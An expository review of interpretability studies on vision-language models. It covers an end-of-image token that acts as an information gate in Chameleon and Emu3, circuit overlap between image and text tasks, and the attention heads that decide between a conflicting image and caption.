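Chameleon, from Meta, and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are native multimodal models. Their developers trained them from scratch on images and text in one sequence of tokens, instead of attaching an image encoder to an existing language model. Both can also generate images. An end-of-image token separates the image from the text that follows. Every token in that text can attend to the end-of-image token, which can itself attend to every token in the image.

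In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that much of the image information reaches the text through this one token. They compared the two native models with four built on existing language models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. Each released version of Emu3 specialised in either generating or understanding images, so the researchers first fine-tuned the image-generating version to do both.

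The researchers first looked for tokens that receive a large share of the text's attention and also contain information about the picture. In layers 2 to 6 of Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt. In later layers, the last image token received up to 86%.

To measure how much information each token held about a picture's content, Serra and colleagues gave the models 10,000 pictures of animals from 100 classes. For each picture, they found the 30 others with the most similar states at the same token position and calculated the share that showed the same kind of animal. In Chameleon, this share rose above 0.4 for the end-of-image token but stayed near zero for the last image token. A token can therefore receive most of the attention without containing much information about what the picture shows. In LLaVA-OneVision,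 the ordinary image tokens scored above 0.4, while the end-of-image token fell below 0.1 in later layers.

Serra and colleagues then blocked the flow of information to the text from either the end-of-image token or the image tokens. VQAv2 is a set of questions about photos. For COCO and Flickr30k, the score measures how closely the model's captions match those written by people.

| Model | Blocked | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k |
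|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Chameleon-7B | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chameleon-7B | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Emu3 | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Emu3 | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
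| LLaVA-OneVision | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking the end-of-image token hurt performance more than blocking all the image tokens. The larger Chameleon-34B also lost almost its entire caption score when this token was blocked. Emu3 relies less on the token, and blocking the image tokens hurt its performance on questions more than blocking the end-of-image token did. The other three models, like LLaVA-OneVision, lost little when the text couldn't read the end-of-image token.

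Some of these losses may reflect damage to the model's normal operation rather than missing information. LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.00 on VQAv2 when text tokens couldn't attend to image tokens, but a model without access to the image should still get some answers right by guessing, as LLaVA-1.5-7B did on GQA. The zero therefore can't simply measure how much the image contributes.

There is a similar doubt about Chameleon's last image token. Blocking only that token lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's COCO score from 0.48 to 0.32, even though the token's states reveal little about the picture. Removing a token that receives most of the attention can change the output of many heads, regardless of what information the token holds. In Chameleon-34B, blocking the last image token had almost no effect.

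### Editing the end-of-image token

Backup routes also make the evidence for a gate harder to interpret. The heavy loss in Chameleon when the text can't read the end-of-image token shows that the model has no adequate backup for that route. But the smaller loss from blocking the image tokens doesn't show how much the text normally reads from them, because the end-of-image token may have supplied the missing information. Serra and colleagues therefore also tested the gate by editing the end-of-image token.

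They chose 20 kinds of animal, arranged them in ten pairs and took 100 images of each. One pair was a flamingo and a great grey owl. They patched the end-of-image token's state at one layer from the owl run into the flamingo run and let the model complete the sentence "This animal is a".

In about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, the edit made the inserted animal more probable than the one in the picture. Serra and colleagues also compared the full set of next-word probabilities after the edit with the set the model produces for a picture of the inserted animal. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision, the edit had no measurable effect.

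This is stronger evidence than the knockout, for the same reason as the conflict experiment in Qwen3-VL. The image tokens still represented a flamingo and the text tokens could still attend to them, yet the answer usually followed the state inserted at the end-of-image token. That state also came from an ordinary run, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the result.

The edit worked well only when made at least about 30% of the way through the network. Before that point, the token is probably still receiving information from the image, so later layers can overwrite the inserted state.

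But the editing experiment covers only one kind of question. Information about the kind of animal passes through the gate, but information about a colour, a count or the position of a small object might take another route. Emu3's results on VQAv2 make this plausible. One could test it with two pictures of the same animal that differ in only one such detail.

The experiment also doesn't show which way the information goes after the gate. The final position might read the end-of-image token directly, or the question tokens might read it first. Salazar and colleagues excluded this token from both their image group and their text group, so their two routes don't account for a gate. Their results are still evidence against one for recognition in Qwen3-VL, because replacing the ordinary image tokens deep in the network still changed the answer.

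Basu and colleagues had earlier suggested a similar bottleneck in LLaVA, where the model might summarise the image in some of the last image tokens. Neo and colleagues tested this by blocking the last row of image tokens from attending to the others, and LLaVA's performance did not change. LLaVA therefore did not need the summary to answer their questions, but it could still normally use one and have relied on a backup route when the summary was blocked.

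### Training without the gate

Serra and colleagues next tried to spread the transfer over more tokens. They fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while blocking attention from the text tokens to the end-of-image token. For comparison, they repeated the training without this restriction.

After the restricted training, the models performed almost as well with the token blocked as with all tokens available. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap remained large. The architecture therefore permits other routes, and a fairly small amount of training is enough to make them work.

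Serra and colleagues describe this as removing the gate, but their test is another knockout, which shows only that the models can now work without the end-of-image token. The training may just have created a backup route, and the models may still use the token when it is available. Repeating the animal edit on the fine-tuned models would help settle this, since inserting an owl's state should have much less effect if the gate is gone.

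The reason the gate forms is also uncertain. Serra and colleagues propose three causes: training a model to generate images as well as text, training it from scratch on both, and using an image encoder that records local visual detail instead of meaning. Each would keep the representations of images and text apart. In Chameleon, the typical cosine similarity between the two stays below 0.10 throughout the network, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rises to 0.5.

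Generating images can't be enough to produce a gate, because Janus and VILA-U generate images and don't have one. The other two causes are harder to separate, because Chameleon and Emu3 were the only models in the comparison trained from scratch on both kinds of data, and both also use the same type of image encoder, VQ-GAN.

### Influential tokens outside the object

In a model without a single gate, the answer may depend on many image tokens, and the important ones seem likely to lie on the object in question. Neo and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5 by replacing selected image tokens with an average token before they entered the language model. The objects covered about 2% to 4% of the picture.

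When Neo and colleagues replaced an object's own tokens, 12.6 on average, a third of the previously correct answers to questions such as "What is on the bed?" became wrong. When they also replaced the tokens immediately around the object, 33.4 in total, the share rose to 87%. Replacing 40 random tokens had no effect on these answers. Replacing a few unusually large background tokens, which other researchers had suggested hold information about the whole image, changed only 3% of the answers.

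In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) report a different pattern. They added noise to an image, then restored the original state of a single token at a single layer of the image encoder. For CLIP, they measured the token's influence with a restoration score based on the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", instead of the probability of an answer. They compared this influence with the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the object, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover.

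Across 100 examples, the correlation was only 0.062. In six larger models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09. Several of the most influential tokens in CLIP were entirely outside the box.

But the overlap measure may exaggerate the mismatch. A patch inside a box the size of 20 patches has an overlap of 1/20, or 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues highlight a token with an influence of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as evidence of a mismatch, but a token in the middle of the object could have these values. The measure also gives tokens inside large objects lower values than tokens inside small ones, which can weaken the correlation. Recording whether each patch lies inside or outside the box would avoid both problems.

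The results for the larger models are harder to interpret. The influence score uses the similarity between an image vector and a text vector, but models such as LLaVA generate words instead of producing such a similarity. The paper applies "the same causal tracing procedure" to them without specifying what replaces the similarity in the score.

Salazar and colleagues caution that patching a corrupted image can activate mechanisms the model does not normally use. A background token that contains a summary of the whole scene might become influential when everything around it is noise but be unnecessary when the object's own tokens are intact. The small effect of replacing the large background tokens in LLaVA is consistent with this.

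Another experiment confirms that the object's own tokens matter in LLaVA, at least for locating it. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked all tokens after the image from reading the object's tokens. Blocking them in the early to middle layers clearly reduced performance, but blocking them in later layers hardly changed it.

Influence outside the object is also partly compatible with dependence on the object's location. In the replacement experiment, including the neighbouring tokens raised the damage from 33% to 87%, so information about an object extends beyond its edges. A neighbouring patch may hold much of that information even if it has zero overlap with the object.

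## Counting in pictures and in words: shared and separate circuits

A vision-language model can count the bananas in a photo or the times the word "banana" appears in a list. It may use the same components for both tasks or different ones. This matters for comparison because, to check whether the number of bananas in a photo matches the number in its caption, the model needs both numbers in a form that a single component can compare.

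*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) looks for the components that three adapter models use when given the same problem as an image and as text.

### Five problems in two formats

Each prompt has three parts: the data (an image or a short text), the question, and the final position, where the model produces its answer. The question is nearly the same in both formats. In the counting task, the data is a list of seven objects or a picture of objects. In the arithmetic task, it is a calculation such as 56 + 14, either as text or printed on a white image. In the colour-ordering task, the model has to name the colour of an object in a given position, such as third from the left. In the factual recall task, the model gets a name or a photo and has to identify an athlete's sport, a musician's instrument or a landmark's country. In the last task, it has to classify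 a scene as happy, sad or neutral.

The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's accuracy was with text than with images. A minus sign means the model did better with images.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | +8.4 | −16.8 | +15.9 |
| Arithmetic | +31.6 | +3.0 | +11.5 |
| Colour ordering | +12.6 | −3.2 | +30.1 |
| Factual recall | +5.4 | +38.4 | +14.2 |
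| Sentiment | +4.8 | +28.6 | +6.1 |

Text gave the better result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Part of the gap may arise because the two formats don't always require the same steps. For example, the model has to recognise Dennis Rodman in a photo, whereas a text that mentions him gives his name.

### Estimating what each component contributes

The circuits in this study consist of attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons, each at a particular position. Ordinary patching, which uses a second prompt with a different answer, would have to test these components one at a time, and a network has far too many neurons and positions for that.

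Attribution patching estimates the effect of every replacement at once. Let a be a component's output on the original prompt and a′ its output on the second prompt. Let LD be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the second prompt's answer. Replacing a with a′ then changes LD by approximately

(a′ − a) · ∂LD/∂a.

A single backward pass through the network calculates this derivative for all components. The estimate is exact only if the derivative stays the same between a and a′. Suppose LD rises by the same amount as a until a reaches 1, then stays flat. Changing a from 3 to 0 lowers LD by 1, but the derivative at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

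To reduce this error, Nikankin and colleagues average the derivative over five inputs spaced evenly between the second prompt and the original:

E = |(a′ − a) · (1/5) Σ ∂LD/∂a|.

If a takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 at these inputs, the derivative is 1 at the first and 0 at the others. The average derivative is 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.6. This is still too low, but the component no longer looks useless. Because of the absolute value, components that work against the right answer can also score high.

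Nikankin and colleagues then kept the highest-scoring components and tested them on new prompts. The kept components worked normally, while all others received their outputs from the second prompt. Faithfulness measures how much of the intact model's performance survives:

(LD_circuit − LD_none) / (LD_full − LD_none),

where LD_none is the value when every component receives its output from the second prompt. They accepted the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. These circuits contained between 1% and 20% of all components for text and between 3% and 20% for images. The test uses real replacements, so a poor estimate can make a circuit larger than necessary, but it can't make a useless one pass.

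### How much the circuits overlap

To measure overlap, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 components each that share 30 overlap by 30/170, or about 18%. They then rescaled the result so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0% and identical circuits score 100%.

The text and image circuits overlapped by 18% on average. At the data positions, the overlap was close to zero. Individual words have no counterparts among the image patches, so for these positions the researchers compared only which heads and neurons the circuits contained, regardless of position. At the question positions, the overlap was 12%, even though the words were the same in both versions. It was highest at the answer position, at 38%.

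These figures may understate how much circuitry the two tasks share, because the circuits differ in size. For colour ordering in Qwen2-VL-7B, the text circuit contained 2% of the components and the image circuit 8%. Even if the image circuit included the entire text circuit, the overlap before rescaling would be only 25%. Comparing with random circuits corrects for accidental overlap but not for this upper limit.

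### Different components that do the same job

Two circuits can share few components and still do the same thing. Nikankin and colleagues tested for this by swapping parts between the text and image circuits. On text prompts, for example, they kept the text circuit's data and answer parts but replaced its question part with the one from the image circuit. They also swapped parts in the other direction, and measured faithfulness again after the swaps. On their scale, 0 is the score with random components in the swapped part, and 1 is the original circuit's score.

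Exchanging the question or answer parts had little effect, but exchanging the data parts reduced faithfulness to about the level of random components.

Redundancy could explain why such different question parts are interchangeable. Suppose four attention heads can each copy a count to the answer position, and any two are enough to reach 80% faithfulness. If two heads score highest with text and the other two with images, the circuits share no heads, but either pair works in both formats. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a model has separate mechanisms for pictures and words. The failed exchange at the data positions is stronger evidence of a difference, because the components that processed the text could not take over processing the image.

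This makes some sense for counting. In a list, the word "banana" already identifies the object, but in a picture the model has to determine which patches belong to a banana and which bananas are separate. After that, the remaining steps can be the same.

### When image tokens become text-like

The exchange works at the question positions, so image information must reach them in a form that the components for text can use. Nikankin and colleagues therefore measured how closely image tokens resemble text in each layer. For each image token, they took the highest cosine similarity to any token in the matching text, then averaged these values. The average rose gradually and peaked late in the network, after the text positions had already taken in much of the image information. Gemma-3-12B was an exception, with high similarity through most of its layers.

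*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) uses a more specific measure than cosine similarity, which doesn't show what the tokens have in common. The researchers connected a CLIP image encoder to Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear adapter between them. Because the language model didn't change, they could examine it with existing sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a large set, and researchers can describe a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

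For 1,000 images, Venhoff and colleagues removed very common features and took the three that the image tokens activated most strongly. GPT-4o judged whether any of these features' descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. The match rate rose steeply in the middle-to-late layers and levelled off at about layer 18. The autoencoders' reconstruction error, which is large when an image token doesn't resemble the text representations they were trained on, settled at about the same layer.

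The fixed language model makes this measurement possible but also limits what it shows. A language model trained on images could learn to use them in earlier layers, in a form that the original text features don't capture. Venhoff and colleagues did not test such models. The model they used was also weak on some tasks, and scored 39.6% on GQA, far below LLaVA-1.5-7B.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B, a model trained on images. They replaced each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer's output using a small number of active features. They trained the transcoders on both text and images, then traced how the features influenced one another and the answer. Features that responded to both something's appearance and its meaning in text emerged at about layer 20 of 34, although some features for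 numerals seemed to combine the two earlier.

The depths in the two studies are fairly close, at about 0.69 of the way through the network for Gemma-2-2B and 0.59 for Gemma-3-4B. But Yang and colleagues labelled and grouped features by hand in individual examples, and they did not give the model the same problem as both an image and text. Their results therefore can't show how much of an image circuit the model also uses for text.

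### Arithmetic and counting with visual features

Two of Yang and colleagues' examples show what a model might do before image and text features merge. When the picture contained the sum 1 + 2, the middle layers had visual features for the numeral 3, including one that responded mainly to the area around the 3 on a chart's axis. Other features responded to groups of three objects. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the calculation with visual features, while a later group of features for mathematical operations may do it more abstractly. But they acknowledge that features that perform a calculation are hard to distinguish from those that represent its result.

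In the other example, the model was given an image of a hand with six fingers and answered "5". Yang and colleagues found a path from the image through a visual feature for hands to the number five, but no feature for six or for six objects. The model seems to have recalled how many fingers a hand usually has instead of counting them. The missing feature is weaker evidence for this than the path, since the transcoders may have failed to capture it.

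Yang and colleagues also tested whether such features control the answer. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", then suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated those from a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth. This shows the visual features can determine which word the model produces, although the researchers judged their interventions by inspecting individual outputs instead of measuring a success rate.

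### Feeding later image states into earlier layers

If image tokens become text-like too late, giving the early layers a later version of those tokens should help. Nikankin and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which requires no training. They ran the model on an image prompt and saved the image tokens' states from a window of one, three or five layers. They then reran it on the same prompt with the saved states inserted at earlier layers.

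Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. It helped little with factual recall. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, which have no text versions, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points, depending on the model. Repeating the procedure within a run lowered accuracy again in almost every case.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. If they measured the gain on the same questions they used to choose the layers, some of it comes from luck.

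Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, which could help even if they don't become more like text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied it to the text prompts, where it produced a smaller gain than on images in roughly 79% of cases. But text prompts often leave little room for improvement. Qwen2-VL-7B solves 99.2% of the arithmetic problems in text, so back-patching can add at most 0.8 points there, compared with 32.4 for images.

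The layers that worked best also leave the question open. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, copying states from layer 11 to layer 7 gave the best result for arithmetic, so the useful states did not come from an especially late layer.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that image tokens need more processing before the text positions use them. This fits the finding by Palacios and colleagues that skipping some layers at the image positions hurts a model even when the text doesn't yet depend on the image. It is less clear whether the later states are useful because they resemble text. To test this, researchers could shift early image states towards the matching text without extra processing and see whether accuracy rises by a similar amount.

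### The same question, with different answers

These internal differences could matter even when a model reads an image perfectly. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on questions in three formats: text, an image of the text, and a mixture of the two. They first asked each model to transcribe the image. Their main results count only the questions where the model got every letter and digit right.

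Models gave the same answer in all three formats on between 6.6% (DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny) and 90.7% (GPT-5-mini) of questions. Of the questions GPT-5-mini solved in at least one format, it failed 8.7% in another. Most models did better when the text in the image was red or yellow instead of black.

The lowest scores partly reflect a lack of ability. A model that guesses independently among four options gives the same answer all three times in only 6.25% of cases. Strong models might also change some answers if the text were reworded, so comparing two wordings would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the format.

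Van Sprang and colleagues tested models on newly generated systems of equations, which the models could not have seen in training. Nine models did better with text and six with images. InternVL3-2B solved 14.0% of the systems as text and 33.3% as images. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that models are inherently better with text.

For the open models, Van Sprang and colleagues also measured how often the internal representation of a photo was closer to that of its correct label than to that of any other label. Models that scored higher gave more consistent answers. This would be expected if a shared representation leads to the same answer, but better models may simply do well on both measures. They did not test whether making the representations more similar improves consistency.

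### A shared space for concepts

If question and answer components work with information from either format, they may read it in a common form. The best evidence for such a form comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. It introduces the Jacobian lens, an extension of the logit lens. Before applying the output matrix to a state h from layer ℓ, the lens multiplies it by

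J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ,

taken over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later positions. This gives each word a direction in layer ℓ that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce the word now or later.

When a prompt in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "long". Two languages can therefore share an intermediate representation that affects the output.

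The same representation can also serve several tasks. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, replacements produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the replacements raised this to 101. Replacements worked poorly for numbers, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens doesn't find the right directions for them.

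A shared form would help explain why Nikankin and colleagues could exchange question parts, since components that read and write the same representations can replace one another. But not every computation uses the shared form. In one experiment, the model read text with lines of a fixed width. When asked how many characters a line contained, it answered 46, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke the line when it only had to continue the text. Both tasks require the line length, but only the stated number depended on the shared representation.

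All these exchanges used text. The paper describes one readout in which the lens shows the model recognising an image of a face, but a readout alone doesn't show that pictures and words share a representation the model uses. A direct test would give the model a picture of three bananas and, separately, a list of three, and ask each time for the count plus two. If exchanging "three" for "four" in the middle layers changed both answers from five to six, both would depend on a shared representation of the count.

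## When image and caption disagree: the attention heads that choose

If a photo shows three bananas and its caption mentions four, a model asked for the number must follow either the photo or the caption. This choice is arbitration, and the model can make it without comparing the two sources.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, studied this choice with mismatched pairs, such as a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They took images from five datasets and gave each image a caption with a randomly chosen wrong label. Four of the datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100 and Pascal VOC) show objects and animals. The fifth, CUB-Color, shows birds, and its captions give the wrong colour. Each prompt asked about one source ("What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?") and listed five possible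 answers, including the right label and the label from the other source.

They tested four models with 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. When the image and caption disagreed, accuracy was in almost every case lower than when the model received only the source it was asked about, and most wrong answers came from the other source. Adding a second source that agreed with the first usually helped. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports lower accuracy on mismatched pairs than on matching ones in all the models it covers.

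The models differed in which source they favoured. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often reported what the image showed when prompted for the caption. Qwen2.5-VL usually reported the requested source on Pascal VOC, with 91.7% accuracy for images and 86.0% for captions. On CIFAR-100, it scored 98.4% for captions but only 31.4% for images.

CIFAR images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and poor image quality may make a model less likely to rely on the image. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B photos with contradictory text and asked questions that didn't specify which source to use. When the model had only the photo, heavy blurring lowered its accuracy from 85.4% to 65.1%. When it also had the conflicting text, blurring lowered the share of answers that matched the photo from 47.3% to 3.2%. A model can therefore disregard a source even when it could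 answer fairly well from that source alone.

### Three explanations for the errors

Hua and colleagues considered three reasons why a model might report information from the wrong source. It might fail to represent one of the sources, fail to detect that the two disagree, or represent the wrong one more strongly.

To test whether the models represent both sources, the researchers trained one linear probe to read the image's label from the models' internal states and another to read the caption's label. After the early layers, both probes were highly accurate whichever source the prompt asked for, so the models had the information they needed.

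A third probe classified whether image and caption agreed. Its accuracy rose through the network to nearly 100% in the last layers, and always peaked later than that of the probes for the individual labels. To check that the probe had not just memorised particular combinations, Hua and colleagues divided the labels into three groups, trained it on two and tested it on the third. It was as accurate on new labels as on familiar ones in the middle layers, and slightly less accurate near the end. The probe generalised less well to pairs with one familiar and one new label. These pairs never match, but in the earliest layers it classified all of them as consistent.

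If the linear probe's accuracy on this task is near 100%, the network has computed something that depends on the image and caption jointly, beyond representing both labels. If an internal state were just the sum of an image part and a caption part, the probe's score would also be a sum of one term from each, and the probe would misclassify at least one of the four pairs that any two labels can form. Its accuracy could then be at most 75%, assuming half the pairs match and all labels are equally common.

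This may be a by-product of choosing an answer. When the photo and caption both indicate a dog, one answer is clearly the most plausible, but when they indicate different animals, two answers are plausible. A probe could detect this uncertainty even if no component had compared the caption with the photo. Hua and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information, and a model can encode a mismatch without reporting it.

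To test whether the models represent one source more strongly, Hua and colleagues clustered the models' internal states for mismatched pairs by similarity. For example, the pairs might be a dog photo captioned "cat", a dog photo captioned "bird", a horse photo captioned "cat" and a horse photo captioned "bird". The model represents the image more strongly if the two dog photos form one cluster and the two horse photos another, and the caption more strongly if the clusters are "cat" and "bird". V-measure scores how well the clusters match a set of labels, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. Hua and colleagues calculated it for the image labels and for the caption labels, then subtracted the other source's score from the requested source's score.

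Across all combinations of model, dataset and request, this difference had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL's image reports, the difference was 0.567 on Pascal VOC and −0.277 on CIFAR-100.

These figures come from the last layer, which makes the correlation less surprising. The model is about to produce its answer there, so states that lead to "dog" should resemble one another, and the clusters may simply reflect the model's choice of answer. The pattern across layers is more informative. On CIFAR-100, Qwen2.5-VL's states always followed the caption more closely, even when the prompt asked about the image. On Pascal VOC, they reorganised to match the request.

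### Router heads and promotion heads

Hua and colleagues then looked for attention heads that influence the choice in Qwen2.5-VL. They multiplied the output of one head at the final position by a factor α, using 21 values from −10 to 10, and left everything else unchanged. A factor of 1 has no effect, 0 removes the head's output, and a negative factor reverses it. They tested this on 100 mismatched pairs from Pascal VOC, each with one prompt about the image and one about the caption.

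If raising α increases accuracy for both requests, Hua and colleagues call the head a router head, because it favours whichever source the prompt asks for. An image promotion head always favours the image, so raising α improves answers about images and worsens answers about captions. A caption promotion head does the opposite. To rule out general damage, they also required that answers that stopped matching one source match the other instead.

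The examples are a router head (L11H14, meaning head 14 in layer 11), an image promotion head (L19H26) and a caption promotion head (L13H26). The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's percentage accuracy when α is 10 for one of these heads.

| Dataset and requested source | Unchanged | L11H14 (router) | L19H26 (image) | L13H26 (caption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, image | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
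| CIFAR-10, image | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-100, image | 31.4 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 24.5 |
| ImageNet100, image | 88.3 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| CUB-Color, image | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
| Pascal VOC, caption | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10, caption | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100, caption | 98.4 | 97.5 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet100, caption | 86.6 | 88.3 | 68.0 | 95.2 |
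| CUB-Color, caption | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

Both promotion heads had the expected effect on every dataset. The router head transferred less well, lowering accuracy slightly for the CIFAR captions, where there was almost no room for improvement, and by 4.9 points for the CUB-Color captions. Hua and colleagues searched the whole network and chose heads whose scaling improved performance on Pascal VOC, so the gains there partly reflect selection, and the other datasets provide a fairer test.

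No single head controls the choice. Even with the router head's output at ten times its normal strength, Qwen2.5-VL got only 40.6% of the CIFAR-100 images right.

Scaling a head also changed how the states clustered, usually in the same direction as accuracy. For the CUB-Color captions, however, accuracy fell even though scaling the router head made the states follow the captions more closely (the V-measure difference rose by 0.046). A representation that favours the right source is therefore not always enough to produce the right answer.

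### The words that name the source

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at the words of the instruction as well as the final position. Each of their 2,000 examples combines a photo, a text that supports a different answer, and an instruction such as "You should follow the textual context rather than the visual content."

They used knockouts in windows of three layers, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. To measure the effect, they took only the probabilities of the two competing answers and rescaled them to sum to 1. With P as the distribution before the knockout, P̃ the one after it, and p and p̃ the corresponding probabilities of the requested source's answer, the measure is

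I = sign(p̃ − p) · KL(P ‖ P̃).

For example, if the probability of the requested source's answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.37 and I is −0.37. Because of the rescaling, the measure captures the choice between the answers but misses general damage. It would stay the same if both answers became a thousand times less probable.

Blocking the instruction words from attending to the photo or text had a large negative effect, while blocking the answer from attending directly to either source had little effect. The instruction words that named the source mattered, but those about the answer's format did not, even when the two swapped places in the prompt.

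This resembles the text-mediated route that Salazar and colleagues found for some questions. Their warning about backup routes also applies here, but when Zhang, Xu and colleagues blocked the direct connection from the instruction words to the answer in the deep layers, the model followed the instruction far less often, so no backup fully replaced it.

They also applied the logit lens to the instruction words in cases where the model followed the instruction. The right answer was ahead of its competitor about half the time in early layers, which is chance level, and more than 95% of the time in deep layers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that early attention layers bring information from both sources to the instruction words and deep ones select between them. When the model failed to follow the instruction, attention still pushed towards the requested source, but the other source's answer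 remained ahead.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers measured how much each head's output at the instruction words increased the right answer's lead, separately for instructions to follow the text and instructions to follow the image. The two sets of 40 highest-scoring heads, each about 5% of all heads, had only five heads in common.

In cases where Qwen2.5-VL had originally followed the instruction, silencing the 40 heads for text lowered its success rate from 100% to about 40%, while silencing random heads had little effect. In cases where it had originally failed, amplifying the top 30 heads raised the rate from 0% to as much as about 60%. Neither test shows how amplification would affect a normal mixture of cases, because one used only successes and the other only failures.

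Silencing 30 heads had little effect on the model's other abilities. Accuracy on questions about text in photos went from 63.1% to 63.3%. It fell from 68.3% to 66.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 66.4% to 65.3% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow written instructions.

The five common heads help with both instructions, much like router heads, but silencing only these five made almost no difference. The model may rely mainly on the heads that favour one source, or five heads may be too few for their loss to matter.

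### Heads from image-only and text-only runs

Pan and colleagues used patching to look for influential heads. For each example, they ran the model three times: with the photo and the conflicting text, with only the photo, and with only the text. They then copied one head's output at the final position from a single-source run into the run with both sources.

They measured the choice with the margin

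Δ = log p(image's answer) − log p(text's answer).

A head's image effect is the increase in Δ when its output is replaced with its output from the photo-only run. Its text effect is the decrease in Δ when the replacement comes from the text-only run. For each example, Pan and colleagues took the smaller of the two effects, counting negative ones as zero, and then averaged the results across examples. A head therefore scores well only if it can push the answer in both directions. Suppose Δ is −0.5 with both sources, 0.7 after patching from the photo-only run and −0.9 after patching from the text-only run. The effects are 1.2 and 0.4, so this example contributes 0.4 to the average.

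Pan and colleagues needed only ten examples to select 30 heads for each model. To steer a model towards one source, they raised these heads' attention scores for that source and lowered them for the other. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B's answers matched each source on the 2,000 examples of MC², which *Instruction Anchor* also builds on.

| Intervention | Steering to image: matches image | Steering to image: matches text | Steering to text: matches image | Steering to text: matches text |
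|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 61.1% | 28.5% | 24.9% | 64.6% |
| 30 selected heads | 79.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 86.8% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 54.8% | 34.9% | 38.5% | 50.6% |
| All heads | 77.1% | 6.1% | 1.1% | 86.7% |

With no intervention, 47.3% of answers matched the image and 42.2% matched the text. Steering the selected heads also worked on three other benchmarks. On CLASH, which pairs photos with short false descriptions, steering towards the image raised the share of answers that matched the image from 66.7% to 81.2%.

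Pan and colleagues take the last row of the table as evidence that effective steering depends on targeting the right heads, because changing every head brought no further gain. But the row also shows that steering works almost as well without selecting heads, probably because the intervention is so strong. In the highest-scoring head, it adds 30 to the attention scores for one source and subtracts 30 from those for the other. The conversion to weights is exponential, so the ratio between the two sources' weights changes by a factor of e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, and the head gives one source almost no weight. Doing this in all heads hides that source from the model, so, as expected, the answer follows the other one.

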